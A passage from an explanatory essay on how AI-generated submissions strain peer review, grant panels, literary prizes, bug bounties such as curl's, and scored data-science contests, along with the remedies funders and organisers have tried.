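Consulting a model before submission can also help. In a randomised experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, also described by Wang and colleagues, authors who were sent AI feedback were about 13% more likely than the control group to revise their paper within a month. A revision that fixes a real mistake improves the paper. Problems start when a decision depends on the model's score, because authors can raise it by changing the wording, which is much easier than running another experiment.

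### How much authority to give it

The best argument for AI review is capacity. At two hours each, one extra human review for every AAAI paper would have taken about 46,000 hours, while AI reviewed them all in a day for less than $23,000. Human review also sets a low standard, since half of the papers NeurIPS accepts would be different with another committee. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors partly cancel out across reviewers, while a shared model repeats its errors on every paper. AI review can also show human prejudices. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which AI reviewers responded to authors' institutions and seniority.

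Having AI give advice without a score keeps most of the extra capacity and avoids many of these risks. An area chair can dismiss a bad criticism, and the AI's preferences matter less. This works best when people can check the advice quickly. The organisers of BOSC, a conference on open-source bioinformatics software, had AI check things like a project's licence and whether its code ran. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reports that reviewers welcomed this but didn't want to give up subjective judgements such as relevance. However, busy people may stop checking the advice. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that could measure this. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, use a model freely, or get structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

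Secret drafting is harder to defend, even when the draft is good. The area chair thinks three experts have read the paper when perhaps two have, and so doesn't know to discount the third review. Secret drafting can also breach confidentiality, because the reviewer may paste unpublished work into a service that the authors never agreed to. ICML's Policy B limits this risk. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers may use institutional subscriptions, consumer accounts that have opted out of training, or models they run themselves, and they remain responsible for everything in their reviews.

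That responsibility would be hard to transfer to a model. ICML and ICLR could punish careless reviewers because those reviewers had papers and reputations to lose. If an AI system rejected a sound paper, the organisers would have to answer for the decision, which they could do properly only if someone had read the paper. That reading would take up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

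## Grant panels and AI-written applications

Grant funders are as short of reviewers as journals and conferences are. Their panels judge work that hasn't been done yet, so a suspicious reviewer can't ask for the data or code. With a chatbot's help, an applicant who couldn't run an experiment can submit a plan that reads much like an expert's, and the funder may not discover the difference until the money is spent.

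Even then, the outcome doesn't prove the panel right or wrong. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine project that researchers abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funding it may still have been a good bet. Nobody sees what the rejected projects would have achieved either. So researchers can't measure a panel's false acceptance rate by planting errors, which is how they measured it for papers.

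Panels look for evidence that applicants can do what they promise, such as existing data, preliminary results and partners who have already agreed to help. A chatbot can't easily supply these, but relying on them puts understudied subjects at a disadvantage. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two hypothetical projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a widely used English-language system and already has data, while the other concerns a small language for which nobody has built a dataset. They argue that if panels keep choosing whichever project is readier to start, the small language will stay poorly studied because it lacks earlier research to build on.

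### A 60% rise in one year

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research for the EU. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Applications per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,928 | About 480 | 12.2% | 8 |
| 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% | 11 |
| 2027 | 7,710 | Up to 373 planned | 4.8% | 21 |

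The 2026 row shows the results announced in September. The ERC (2026) named more grantees in November, so the final rate will be slightly higher.

AI is only one possible reason for the latest jump in applications. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC also widened eligibility for 2027, from 2–7 years after the PhD to 0–10 years. This doubled the window and could in principle explain the whole increase. The budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), but even with 421 awards the success rate would have been only 5.5%.

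Applications had risen by 13% and then 22% before eligibility changed, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). Another 22% rise would have taken the 2027 total to about 5,900. That rise would account for a little over a third of the actual increase, which suggests that the new rule added roughly the rest.

The figures for the ERC's other schemes don't point to a steady AI-driven rise. The ERC reports that applications for Advanced Grants, which fund established researchers, rose by only 3.9% in 2026. Applications for mid-career Consolidator Grants fell by 2%, according to Horizon Europe Ukraine's *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*. Both had risen by about a third the year before. Applications for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, rose by 34%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid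 €594m funding limit* (2026).

In a comment for *Nature*, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London compared growth in applications across several funders. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, it ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's release, but timing is weak evidence. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, rose by more than 80% over seven years, a period that began well before ChatGPT. Researchers also apply more often when money is tight.

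### What each award costs in writing

If a Starting Grant application takes 30 working days to write, successful and unsuccessful applicants together would have spent about 250 days per award in 2025, 340 in 2026 and 620 in 2027. If AI had halved the writing time by 2027, that year's total would be 310 days, only slightly less than in 2026, and reviewers would still have nearly twice as many applications to read per award as the year before.

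There is a reason to expect such savings to disappear. Suppose that a funder offers *m* awards worth *v* each, that applying costs *c*, and that all *n* applicants have the same chance, *m*/*n*. People keep applying as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost, so the number of applicants rises until

*m* × *v* / *n* = *c*, which means that *n* × *c* = *m* × *v*

The left side of the second equation is the total cost of writing, which depends only on the money on offer. If AI halves *c*, the number of applicants doubles, so the total cost of writing stays the same and the amount of reviewing doubles. The effect will be weaker in practice, because real applicants aren't this calculating and a funder can run out of eligible researchers. But the equation suggests that making applications easier to write won't by itself reduce the burden of competing.

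The same equation casts doubt on one of UKRI's reforms. Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity" and wants fewer, longer awards. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) notes that larger grants mean fewer competitions but raise the stakes of each application. Merging ten awards into one worth ten times as much leaves *m* × *v* unchanged, so applicants as a group might put just as much effort into applying.

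### AI text in American applications

Most funders keep unsuccessful applications secret, which makes it hard to study how AI affects a proposal's chances. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every application, successful or not, that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for projects due to start in 2021–2025. There were about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH applications. They added the public abstracts of 131,000 awards from the two agencies.

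They identified AI use as Kusumegi and colleagues did, by vocabulary typical of GPT-3.5's rewriting, and estimated what share of each abstract's sentences a model had modified. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with roughly 10–15%.

They also scored each abstract's distinctiveness by how much it differed in meaning from abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high AI use (25th to 75th percentile) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and four among NIH awards. They compared proposals by the same investigator, so the result doesn't simply show that unoriginal people use AI. AI's uniform style doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed their distinctiveness scores.

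The results for funding were split:

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding, high AI use compared with low | No significant difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from funded projects | No significant difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may favour safe projects that will reliably produce papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that template, but they call this speculative. The study can't establish cause, because researchers may use more AI on routine proposals than on unusual ones, in which case the choice of project would explain both the text and the result. The study also covers only abstracts, and the two universities in it may not be typical.

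Even so, the NIH result differs from the one at *Organization Science*, where heavier AI use made no visible difference to how the same author's papers fared. Prose may count for more in a grant application than in a paper because reviewers have no results to judge alongside it.

### Rejection by machine

In June 2026 CRANE, a British cyber security research network, invited applications for pilot projects on topics that included keeping "meaningful human control" over AI systems. It offered up to £50,000 per project from a total of about £580,000, which ultimately came from UKRI. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment" and that award panel members would make the final ranking decisions.

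Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that AI had then rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them. Academics objected, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review for all applicants. Applicants could hardly have guessed from CRANE's wording that initial assessment meant rejection without a human reader. CRANE could argue that it had kept to that wording, since triage is a form of initial assessment, but the panel can't make the final decision on an application it never sees.

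La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, does something similar with more care. For its biomedical grants, it uses models trained on successful applications from earlier years to flag new ones with little chance of funding. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 applications in the latest round. Two people checked each flagged application and put 46 back into consideration, leaving 76 rejected. The foundation sent the other 638 to specialists and funded 34.

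The checkers therefore overruled more than a third of the machine's rejections. Some of the applications they restored may have been weak, since only about 5% of those that reached specialists won funding. The checking also limits how much work triage can save specialists. La Caixa spared its specialists about 11% of the applications, compared with half at CRANE.

Thelwall and colleagues provide the best evidence on how accurate such triage might be. They ran six openly available language models on 2,267 applications made to two UK research councils in 2023 and compared the models' scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members. They had the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, score each application ten times with slightly different instructions, then averaged the scores.

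| Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two outside reviewers | 0.24 |
| The model and one outside reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |
| The model and one panel member | 0.14 |

The model agreed with outside reviewers almost as much as the reviewers agreed with each other, largely because the reviewers agreed so little. Using the model's scores to pick the better of two applications would have matched the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Panel members agreed with each other much more, but they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, so their opinions weren't independent.

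Gemma saw only two sections of each application and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Confidentiality rules required the test to run offline. A current model with the full text might do better, although extra text doesn't always help. In an earlier test on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, Gemma matched the experts best when it read only titles and summaries (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*).

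These correlations give a rough estimate of what CRANE's method would do with a model like Gemma. If reviewers' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers implies that each one's scores correlate at about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with the quality they are all trying to judge. The model's figure would be 0.19/0.49, or about 0.39. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, triage would discard this share of the best tenth of applications:

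| How the funder chooses what to discard | Discards the lowest half | Discards the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 10% |
| By the model's scores | 23% | 2% |
| By one human reviewer's scores | 17% | 1% |

Rejecting half the applications on scores this weak would throw out nearly a quarter of the best ones. A single human reader would do only a little better, so the problem with CRANE's triage was as much how many applications it cut as its use of AI. Discarding the lowest tenth, about what La Caixa does, loses very few of the best applications even without human checks.

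UKRI (2026) plans to have AI assess past applications and to compare its conclusions with the panels' decisions. This is a sensible first step because it puts no applicant at risk. However, it can only show whether AI agrees with the panels, and the past applicants weren't writing for an AI assessor. Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that if funders adopt AI scoring, the system will end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". The American results on distinctiveness suggest that applications were already becoming more like those funders had previously rewarded while people were still judging them.

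### Bans and caps

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications a year. NSF has only encouraged applicants to disclose their use of AI.

The ban will be hard to enforce. The best detectors catch unedited chatbot prose well, so Rees and Wilsdon go a little too far in calling bans on AI writing impossible to police. But few serious applicants would submit such prose for a grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and detectors are much less reliable on text that mixes human and AI writing. The word "substantially" also leaves plenty of room for argument. Almost all the applications that Qian and colleagues studied predate the rule, so their results don't show whether it has changed anything.

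The cap is easier to enforce because NIH only has to count applications. It stops one person from submitting a large number of them, but it doesn't limit how many people apply. The ERC's 2027 rules normally allow one proposal per applicant, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, and the ERC still received 7,710 proposals.

Some funders therefore cap the number of applications from each institution instead. UKRI has allowed each research organisation to lead only one application for a doctoral training award, and it plans to use such limits more often. This reduces the number of applications that reach the funder, but universities then have to hold their own competitions. Salmon quotes a UKRI review which warned that universities may have less experience of selection and choose badly. If each university asks ten teams for a full draft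 before picking one, all ten still have to write one.

Limits on resubmission are more controversial. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council decided in 2025 to stop reviewing applications it had already rejected, unless it had invited the researcher to try again. Critics called the policy "brutal", according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* (2025). Reviewers disagree so much about grants that a single rejection is weak evidence of an application's quality. An application with a 30% chance of success in each round has a 66% chance of succeeding within three rounds, and the rule would reduce that to 30%.

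### Shorter applications, interviews and review by rivals

A funder can also ask for only a short outline at first. Suppose a two-page outline takes five days, and the funder invites four applicants per award to spend another 25 days on a full application. With 21 applicants per award, the applicants' total work falls from about 620 days to about 200. But more people will apply because applying is easier, and an outline contains little except the general idea and the prose, the two things AI supplies most readily.

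Interviews make up for some of this. An applicant who doesn't understand the plan will struggle to explain why it uses one method and not another, or what to do if the first experiment fails. UKRI intends to use interviews for "higher-risk awards where additional assurances are required". But interviews come too late to help with volume. If the ERC interviewed three candidates for each of its 373 awards, its panels would first have to cut 7,710 applications to about 1,100. Interviews also favour people who speak well under pressure, in a language that may not be their own.

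Distributed peer review is the only one of these changes that increases review capacity automatically. Each applicant must review several other applications, so if each application needs five reviews and each applicant writes five, there are always enough reviewers. UKRI plans to use it more widely after trials at its social science and biology councils. Having to write reviews also makes applying more work, which should deter people who would otherwise submit a chatbot's draft in case it gets funded. However, they may use a chatbot to write the reviews too.

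Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. A funder can prevent this by dividing applications into batches with separate budgets and having the applicants in each batch review a different batch, so that no one gains by being harsh. Ensuring that reviewers know enough is harder, because a scheme that attracts many weak applicants also uses them as reviewers.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

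Reviewers can usually pick out the best and worst applications but disagree about those in between. Several funders now draw lots for some awards, according to an article in *Nature*. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯维维, 2026) summarises that article and divides the lottery schemes into three kinds.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the most limited form of lottery. Since 2022 it has treated each application's rank as a range, to reflect the uncertainty in reviewers' scores. If the range crosses the funding line, the panel can enter the application in a draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council has, since 2013, awarded its grants for exploratory research by drawing lots among all applications that meet its standard. The British Academy has done the same with small grants since 2022.

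In Germany, a foundation for innovation in university teaching first holds a lottery to decide who may submit a full application. 陈小美 (2026) reports in *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* that this cut the estimated cost of assessment by about 68%, and that women's share of grants rose from 38% to about 47%. This is the most direct way to reduce wasted writing, because most applicants never write a full proposal.

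Supporters of grant lotteries say luck already decides many awards, and an open draw is quicker and more honest. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) makes this case. Critics reply that experts can judge how well a project fits the methods and open questions of its field, which a draw can't. That is a good objection to a draw among all applications, but a weak one to a draw among those near the funding line if experts can't agree on them.

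AI creates a different problem by making it easy to submit several versions of the same idea. Under ordinary review, this wouldn't help much, because reviewers would give all the versions similar scores. In a draw, each version that passes the threshold is another chance to win. Suppose 1,000 applications pass and the funder draws 100 of them. One application has a 10% chance, but a researcher with five would have about a 41% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). If every researcher submitted five, each would be back to about 10%, and someone would have to check 5,000 applications against the threshold instead of 1,000. A draw therefore needs a limit on entries per person, and probably per team, because colleagues could otherwise each submit a version under their own name.

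Draws can attract more people even without such tricks. Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70%, and the share from Asian applicants grew from 13% to 19%. The Academy wanted this, because many researchers had never applied, assuming they would lose to colleagues at famous universities. But if the number of awards stays the same, a 70% rise cuts each applicant's chance of getting one by about two-fifths.

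The threshold also has to keep out applications that only look competent. If half of those that pass are like this, half of the winners will be too. Under ordinary ranking, experts would have another chance to notice them. A draw limited to near-ties, as in Switzerland, is safer because reviewers still compare all the applications first.

### Judging people instead of proposals

Rees and Wilsdon would rely much less on the written proposal. Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use* says that under their plan, funders would instead choose based on how well the investigators and their teams have performed. AI could then help to draw up a shortlist by checking whether candidates' records are consistent with what their applications promise, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

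A long record of good research is far harder to fake than a well-written application, and a funder can check it. It also lets the panel judge finished work rather than a plan. But a record is only a good signal if it reflects quality, and AI has made parts of it easier to produce too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted AI posted many more preprints, so a funder that counted papers would reward some of the behaviour it wanted to avoid. It would instead have to read a few of each applicant's best papers, which takes reviewers' time.

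Winning a grant also makes later funding more likely, whether or not the winner was better than those who lost. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared recent PhDs who had narrowly won a grant from a large Dutch programme with others who had narrowly missed one and had nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding, a difference of about €180,000. They found no evidence that this was because of what the first grant had helped the winners achieve. Having won seemed to be an advantage in itself, and people who had narrowly missed out also applied less often afterwards.

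A track-record system would probably strengthen this effect. When a funder accepts one application in twenty and reviewers barely agree, chance decides many close calls. If the next panel treats that first grant as evidence of talent, early luck can shape a whole career. Leaving past grants out of the profile would help a little, but grants also pay for the papers, staff and equipment that make a record look strong. Newcomers have little record to assess. The ERC now accepts applicants who have just finished their PhDs, and panels have to judge them mostly on their written plans.

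## Prizes, bug bounties and other open competitions

Organisers of prizes, bug bounties and contests usually have finished work to check, unlike grant panels, but they differ in how they can check it. An editor can judge a short story only by taste. A software team can test a reported security flaw against the program, which takes time. A data-science contest can score an entry against hidden answers in seconds. AI has made entries to all of them easy to produce, but it has harmed some much more than others.

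### A magazine's open inbox

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, accepts stories from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had long received a few plagiarised stories from people who wanted the fee without doing the work. Such submissions rose sharply soon after ChatGPT's release. Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023), a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. On 20 February 2023, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke stopped accepting new ones. Good e-Reader counted 700 stories by people and 500 by machines that February.

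The machine-written stories were bad and Clarke found them easy to reject, but the problem was their number. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes him on two possible remedies, calling detectors unreliable and saying that a submission fee would sacrifice too many legitimate authors.

The magazine reopened in March 2023. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. Software that Clarke wrote now diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue, which only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he instead rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks next time. He moves stories diverted by mistake back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them.

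The queue stops a surge of generated stories from burying the rest, but it doesn't save any time, and Clarke says it has added a lot of work. Its mistakes are tolerable because a wrongly diverted author waits between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer for an answer. A filter with the same error rate would do far more harm if it rejected stories outright.

Submissions rose by about 130 a month in 2025, and so did the number of stories that Clarke suspected but couldn't prove involved AI. Suspected AI use therefore accounts for roughly all of the growth. Only 1.2% of submissions reached the second round, and none of the suspected stories had a chance of doing so.

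By 2026 some stories suspected of using AI were getting into print elsewhere. Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026), another speculative fiction magazine, removed a story whose author had submitted under several pseudonyms and been accused of using AI. Apex Book Company's *AI Statement* announces a similar removal from Apex Magazine. Neither publisher will use detectors. Translunar Travelers Lounge objects to their false positives, but this objection is weaker against the best current detectors than against those of 2023. Apex also won't ask authors for notes or early drafts, so it has little evidence beyond the text and whatever the author says. Its editor, Lesley Conner, complains in Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that she feels obliged to treat every author as a suspect.

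### Prizes for human work

If a person and a language model wrote the same story, word for word, a jury that rewards good stories should treat the two entries alike. A jury that rewards human writing should distinguish between them, but it couldn't do so from the text. It needs a provenance record, meaning evidence of how the entry was made, such as drafts or version history.

In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through the AI detector Pangram, which reported at least some AI use in Nazir's story and two others.

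The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, chose not to use detectors itself, partly because the writers hadn't agreed to have unpublished work fed into them. It interviewed the regional winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and was satisfied that AI had not written the stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, but Granta ended its partnership (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

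In October the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing went to Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe. The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had classed the whole story as AI-generated, apart from an excerpt from someone else's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The prize interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, hired a forensic investigator to examine the files, and let the award stand. Its *Press* page says that there were four Word drafts representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and that the review found no evidence of generative AI.

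File histories are better evidence than style, but they aren't conclusive. They can show that a story wasn't pasted in whole an hour before the deadline. Someone who retyped a chatbot's story over several evenings would leave a more convincing history, though they might struggle to explain in an interview why the plot changed between drafts. Neither review reported any sign of such retyping. Both prizes also had an interest in clearing their own winners, so an entirely independent review would have been stronger evidence.

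The detector's verdict isn't conclusive either. Pangram has rarely flagged human text in published tests, but those tests don't establish its error rate on Caribbean or Zimbabwean literary fiction. Kejera calls detectors biased against speakers of "non-standard" English and links to the Stanford work on seven older detectors, which is weak evidence about Pangram. The worry is still reasonable, because all the writers accused in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Running the same detector on the winners of many other prizes would help show whether the detector or the choice of whom to check is responsible for this pattern.

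Checking whether AI wrote an entry is slow, but a prize needs to do it only for finalists. Out of 7,806 entrants, the Commonwealth Foundation had five regional winners to investigate. It would have been wiser to investigate them before announcing the results, and to warn entrants from the start to keep their drafts. For 2027, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations for every submitted story and from shortlisted writers, and will publish a complaints procedure.

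In photography, origin can matter because the picture is supposed to record something that happened. Nikon disqualified the winner of its 2026 contest for microscope videos after scientists spotted signs of AI-generated footage, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026). The video purported to show cilia, tiny hair-like structures, moving in the airway of a child with a respiratory disease. gen-ai.news' *Nikon microscopic video competition winner disqualified for using generative AI* (2026) reports that Nikon found the entrant had used generative AI in post-processing. A biologist can't learn how cilia move from footage that a model has filled in.

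Judges sometimes miss visible evidence of AI use in an image. *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a contest in the Chinese city of Hohhot gave first prize to a picture of laughing sanitation workers. The organiser revoked the prize and suspended the contest after someone online noticed meaningless characters on the workers' vests. At the Maryland State Fair, the rules were part of the problem. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) describes an outcry over the winner of a category that allowed "embellished" pictures. New rules on generative AI followed.

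A prize that allows AI doesn't have to detect it. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award for short fiction allows it, and *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the award's organisers counted 491 of the latest 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, along with three of the four winners in the general division. If AI use made no difference to an entry's chances, there would be only about a 4% chance that three or more of the four winners had used it. But organisers may question winners more closely than other entrants, so the count could miss more AI use among the losing entries. One of the three winners had also apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Three French entrepreneurs have launched the Prix Pascal specifically for fiction co-written with AI. When The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) covered the launch, the prize had no jury and had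 not declared any prize money.

### Bug reports that take hours to refute

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in software. The payer cares only whether the flaw is real, not who found it or how. But checking whether a flaw is real can take much longer than reporting it.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that much other software relies on. A typical report might say that a function writes past the end of its memory when it receives a certain input. To refute this, a maintainer has to find the code, work out whether an attacker could supply that input, and try to reproduce the fault. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, describes AI reports as long and elaborate, with invented function names and false alarms about common functions, and someone must check each claim by hand.

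| Period | Reports to curl's bounty | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the start of 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| January 2026, until the decision to close | 20 | 0 |

The first row comes from *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, which says bad reports had never been a big problem because they were quick to spot. The second is from *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which classes about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop. Only about 5% were genuine, so about three-quarters were neither genuine nor obviously machine-made, though the team often suspected AI in those too. Filtering out all the obvious slop would have raised the share of genuine reports only to about 6%.

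Two reports a week is about 104 a year. If three members of the security team each spent an hour on every report, they would spend 312 hours a year on triage. That is 60 hours for each real vulnerability if 5% of reports are valid, compared with about 20 hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

By July 2025 curl had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. If a chatbot's report had even a one in 100 chance of earning that much, it would be worth about $11 to someone who spent ten minutes on it. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, and LWN reports that Stenberg told an audience this is why senders call every report critical.

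Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four admitted it, people stopped doing so, which suggests the Caine Prize's declarations may not work well either. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. Then seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* notes that some described real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none identified a security vulnerability. Payments stopped at the end of January 2026.

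Other projects kept their reporting channels open but added requirements for reporters. The web framework Django told them to disclose AI use and verify the claims themselves. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, began to require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, the platform that handles its reports.

AI can still be good at finding flaws. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW topped HackerOne's American ranking of bug hunters. In the month curl closed its bounty, the maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities, one of them rated high severity. The security company AISLE had found all twelve with its AI system. A serious hole in software as widely used as OpenSSL can easily do more harm than the loss of 60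 hours of a maintainer's time.

A ban on AI-assisted reports would reject some of the most valuable ones, and the loss would grow as the models improve. Only honest reporters would obey it. It is more useful to distinguish people who confirm a flaw before reporting it from people who leave that to the maintainers. XBOW's staff, for example, reviewed its findings before submission. The curl project now threatens the second group, whether or not they used AI, saying it will "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Ending the payments was less targeted, because careful researchers lost them too.

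### Contests that a computer can score

In a typical data-science contest, such as those on the platform Kaggle, entrants receive example data with the right answers and must predict the answers for a second set, the test set. The organiser's computer compares the predictions with the hidden answers. Programming contests similarly run each program on inputs its author hasn't seen. Checking is even more reliable for a formal proof, since a program can verify every step. In a contest scored this way, an extra 10,000 bad entries take some computing time and finish at the bottom of the table, but nobody has to read them.

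A contest's scores are reliable only if the answers stay secret. In one Kaggle contest, entrants had to predict how quickly animals listed on the Malaysian site PetFinder.my would be adopted. The winning team had collected answers from the site and hidden them in its code. It used them for only about one animal in ten, so that its score was good but not suspicious. Kaggle disqualified the team in 2020, months after the contest ended, when another contestant found the hidden answers while trying to put the code to use.

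Repeated entries can also gradually reveal the answers to a test, even if nobody steals them. Suppose an entrant submits 700 sets of random guesses for a test set of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set will score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the sets on each question. The result will score about 63% on that test set but 50% on any new one, because the entrant has learned nothing about the subject. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack in 2015.

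An honest entrant can accidentally do the same thing by keeping whichever changes raise the score. AI agents make this more likely because they can try hundreds of variations overnight. Kaggle usually guards against this by showing scores on one part of the test set during the contest and deciding the winner on another part that entrants never get scores for. Many contests also limit the number of entries. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two a week, but in 2015 Baidu's researchers used multiple accounts to send about 200 to its test server. The organisers barred them for a year.

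Automatic scoring can't enforce rules that require human effort. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, an OpenAI system entered separately and solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. The student contest is meant to find the best student programmers, but a correct program doesn't show who wrote it. The finals deal with this by putting the teams in one room on supplied computers. An online contest can forbid AI but, like a literary prize, has difficulty telling whether entrants used it.

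### What checking costs compared with submitting

These times are rough estimates for an entrant who lets AI do the work.

| Competition | Time to produce an entry | Time to reject a bad one | Does origin count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-science contest | Minutes to hours | Seconds of computing | Only if the rules require human work |
| Fiction magazine | Minutes | Minutes | Yes, at the magazines above |
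| Literary prize | Minutes | Minutes for quality, days for origin | Usually |
| Bug bounty | Minutes | Hours | No |

Organisers can't keep up when checking all the entries takes more time than they have. AI increases the number of entries everywhere by making them easier to write, but this does most harm where each entry takes a long time to check. Two reports a week helped to end curl's bounty, while Clarkesworld stays open with more than 1,200 stories a month. Volume also matters, and Clarkesworld did close in 2023 when hundreds of extra stories arrived at once. But it could recover by rearranging its queue, while curl had no equally simple way to refute false reports faster.

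If it matters who or what produced an entry, even a free and perfect test of quality isn't enough to judge it. Organisers can check the origin of a few finalists, supervise the work, or stop considering origin. Bug bounties have always ignored origin, and prizes like the Hoshi award now do too.

Most research papers are more like bug reports than short stories, because AI can write a paper much faster than a reviewer can check it. Paper reviewers usually have less to check against than curl's maintainers, who at least have the code.

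## Limiting, pricing and penalising submissions

When authors can produce papers faster than reviewers can check them, a venue can try to reduce submissions by rationing them, charging for them, or penalising people who send bad ones. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, each of these gives authors more to lose by submitting, so fewer papers with poor prospects are worth sending.

### Four new rules at arXiv

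arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year, starting with computer science surveys and position papers in October 2025. Authors of such papers now have to show that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. The Decoder reports that surveys used to be rare and good, but many had become little more than an "annotated bibliography" that AI could churn out.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Until then, an academic email address had been enough, according to Gault (2026).

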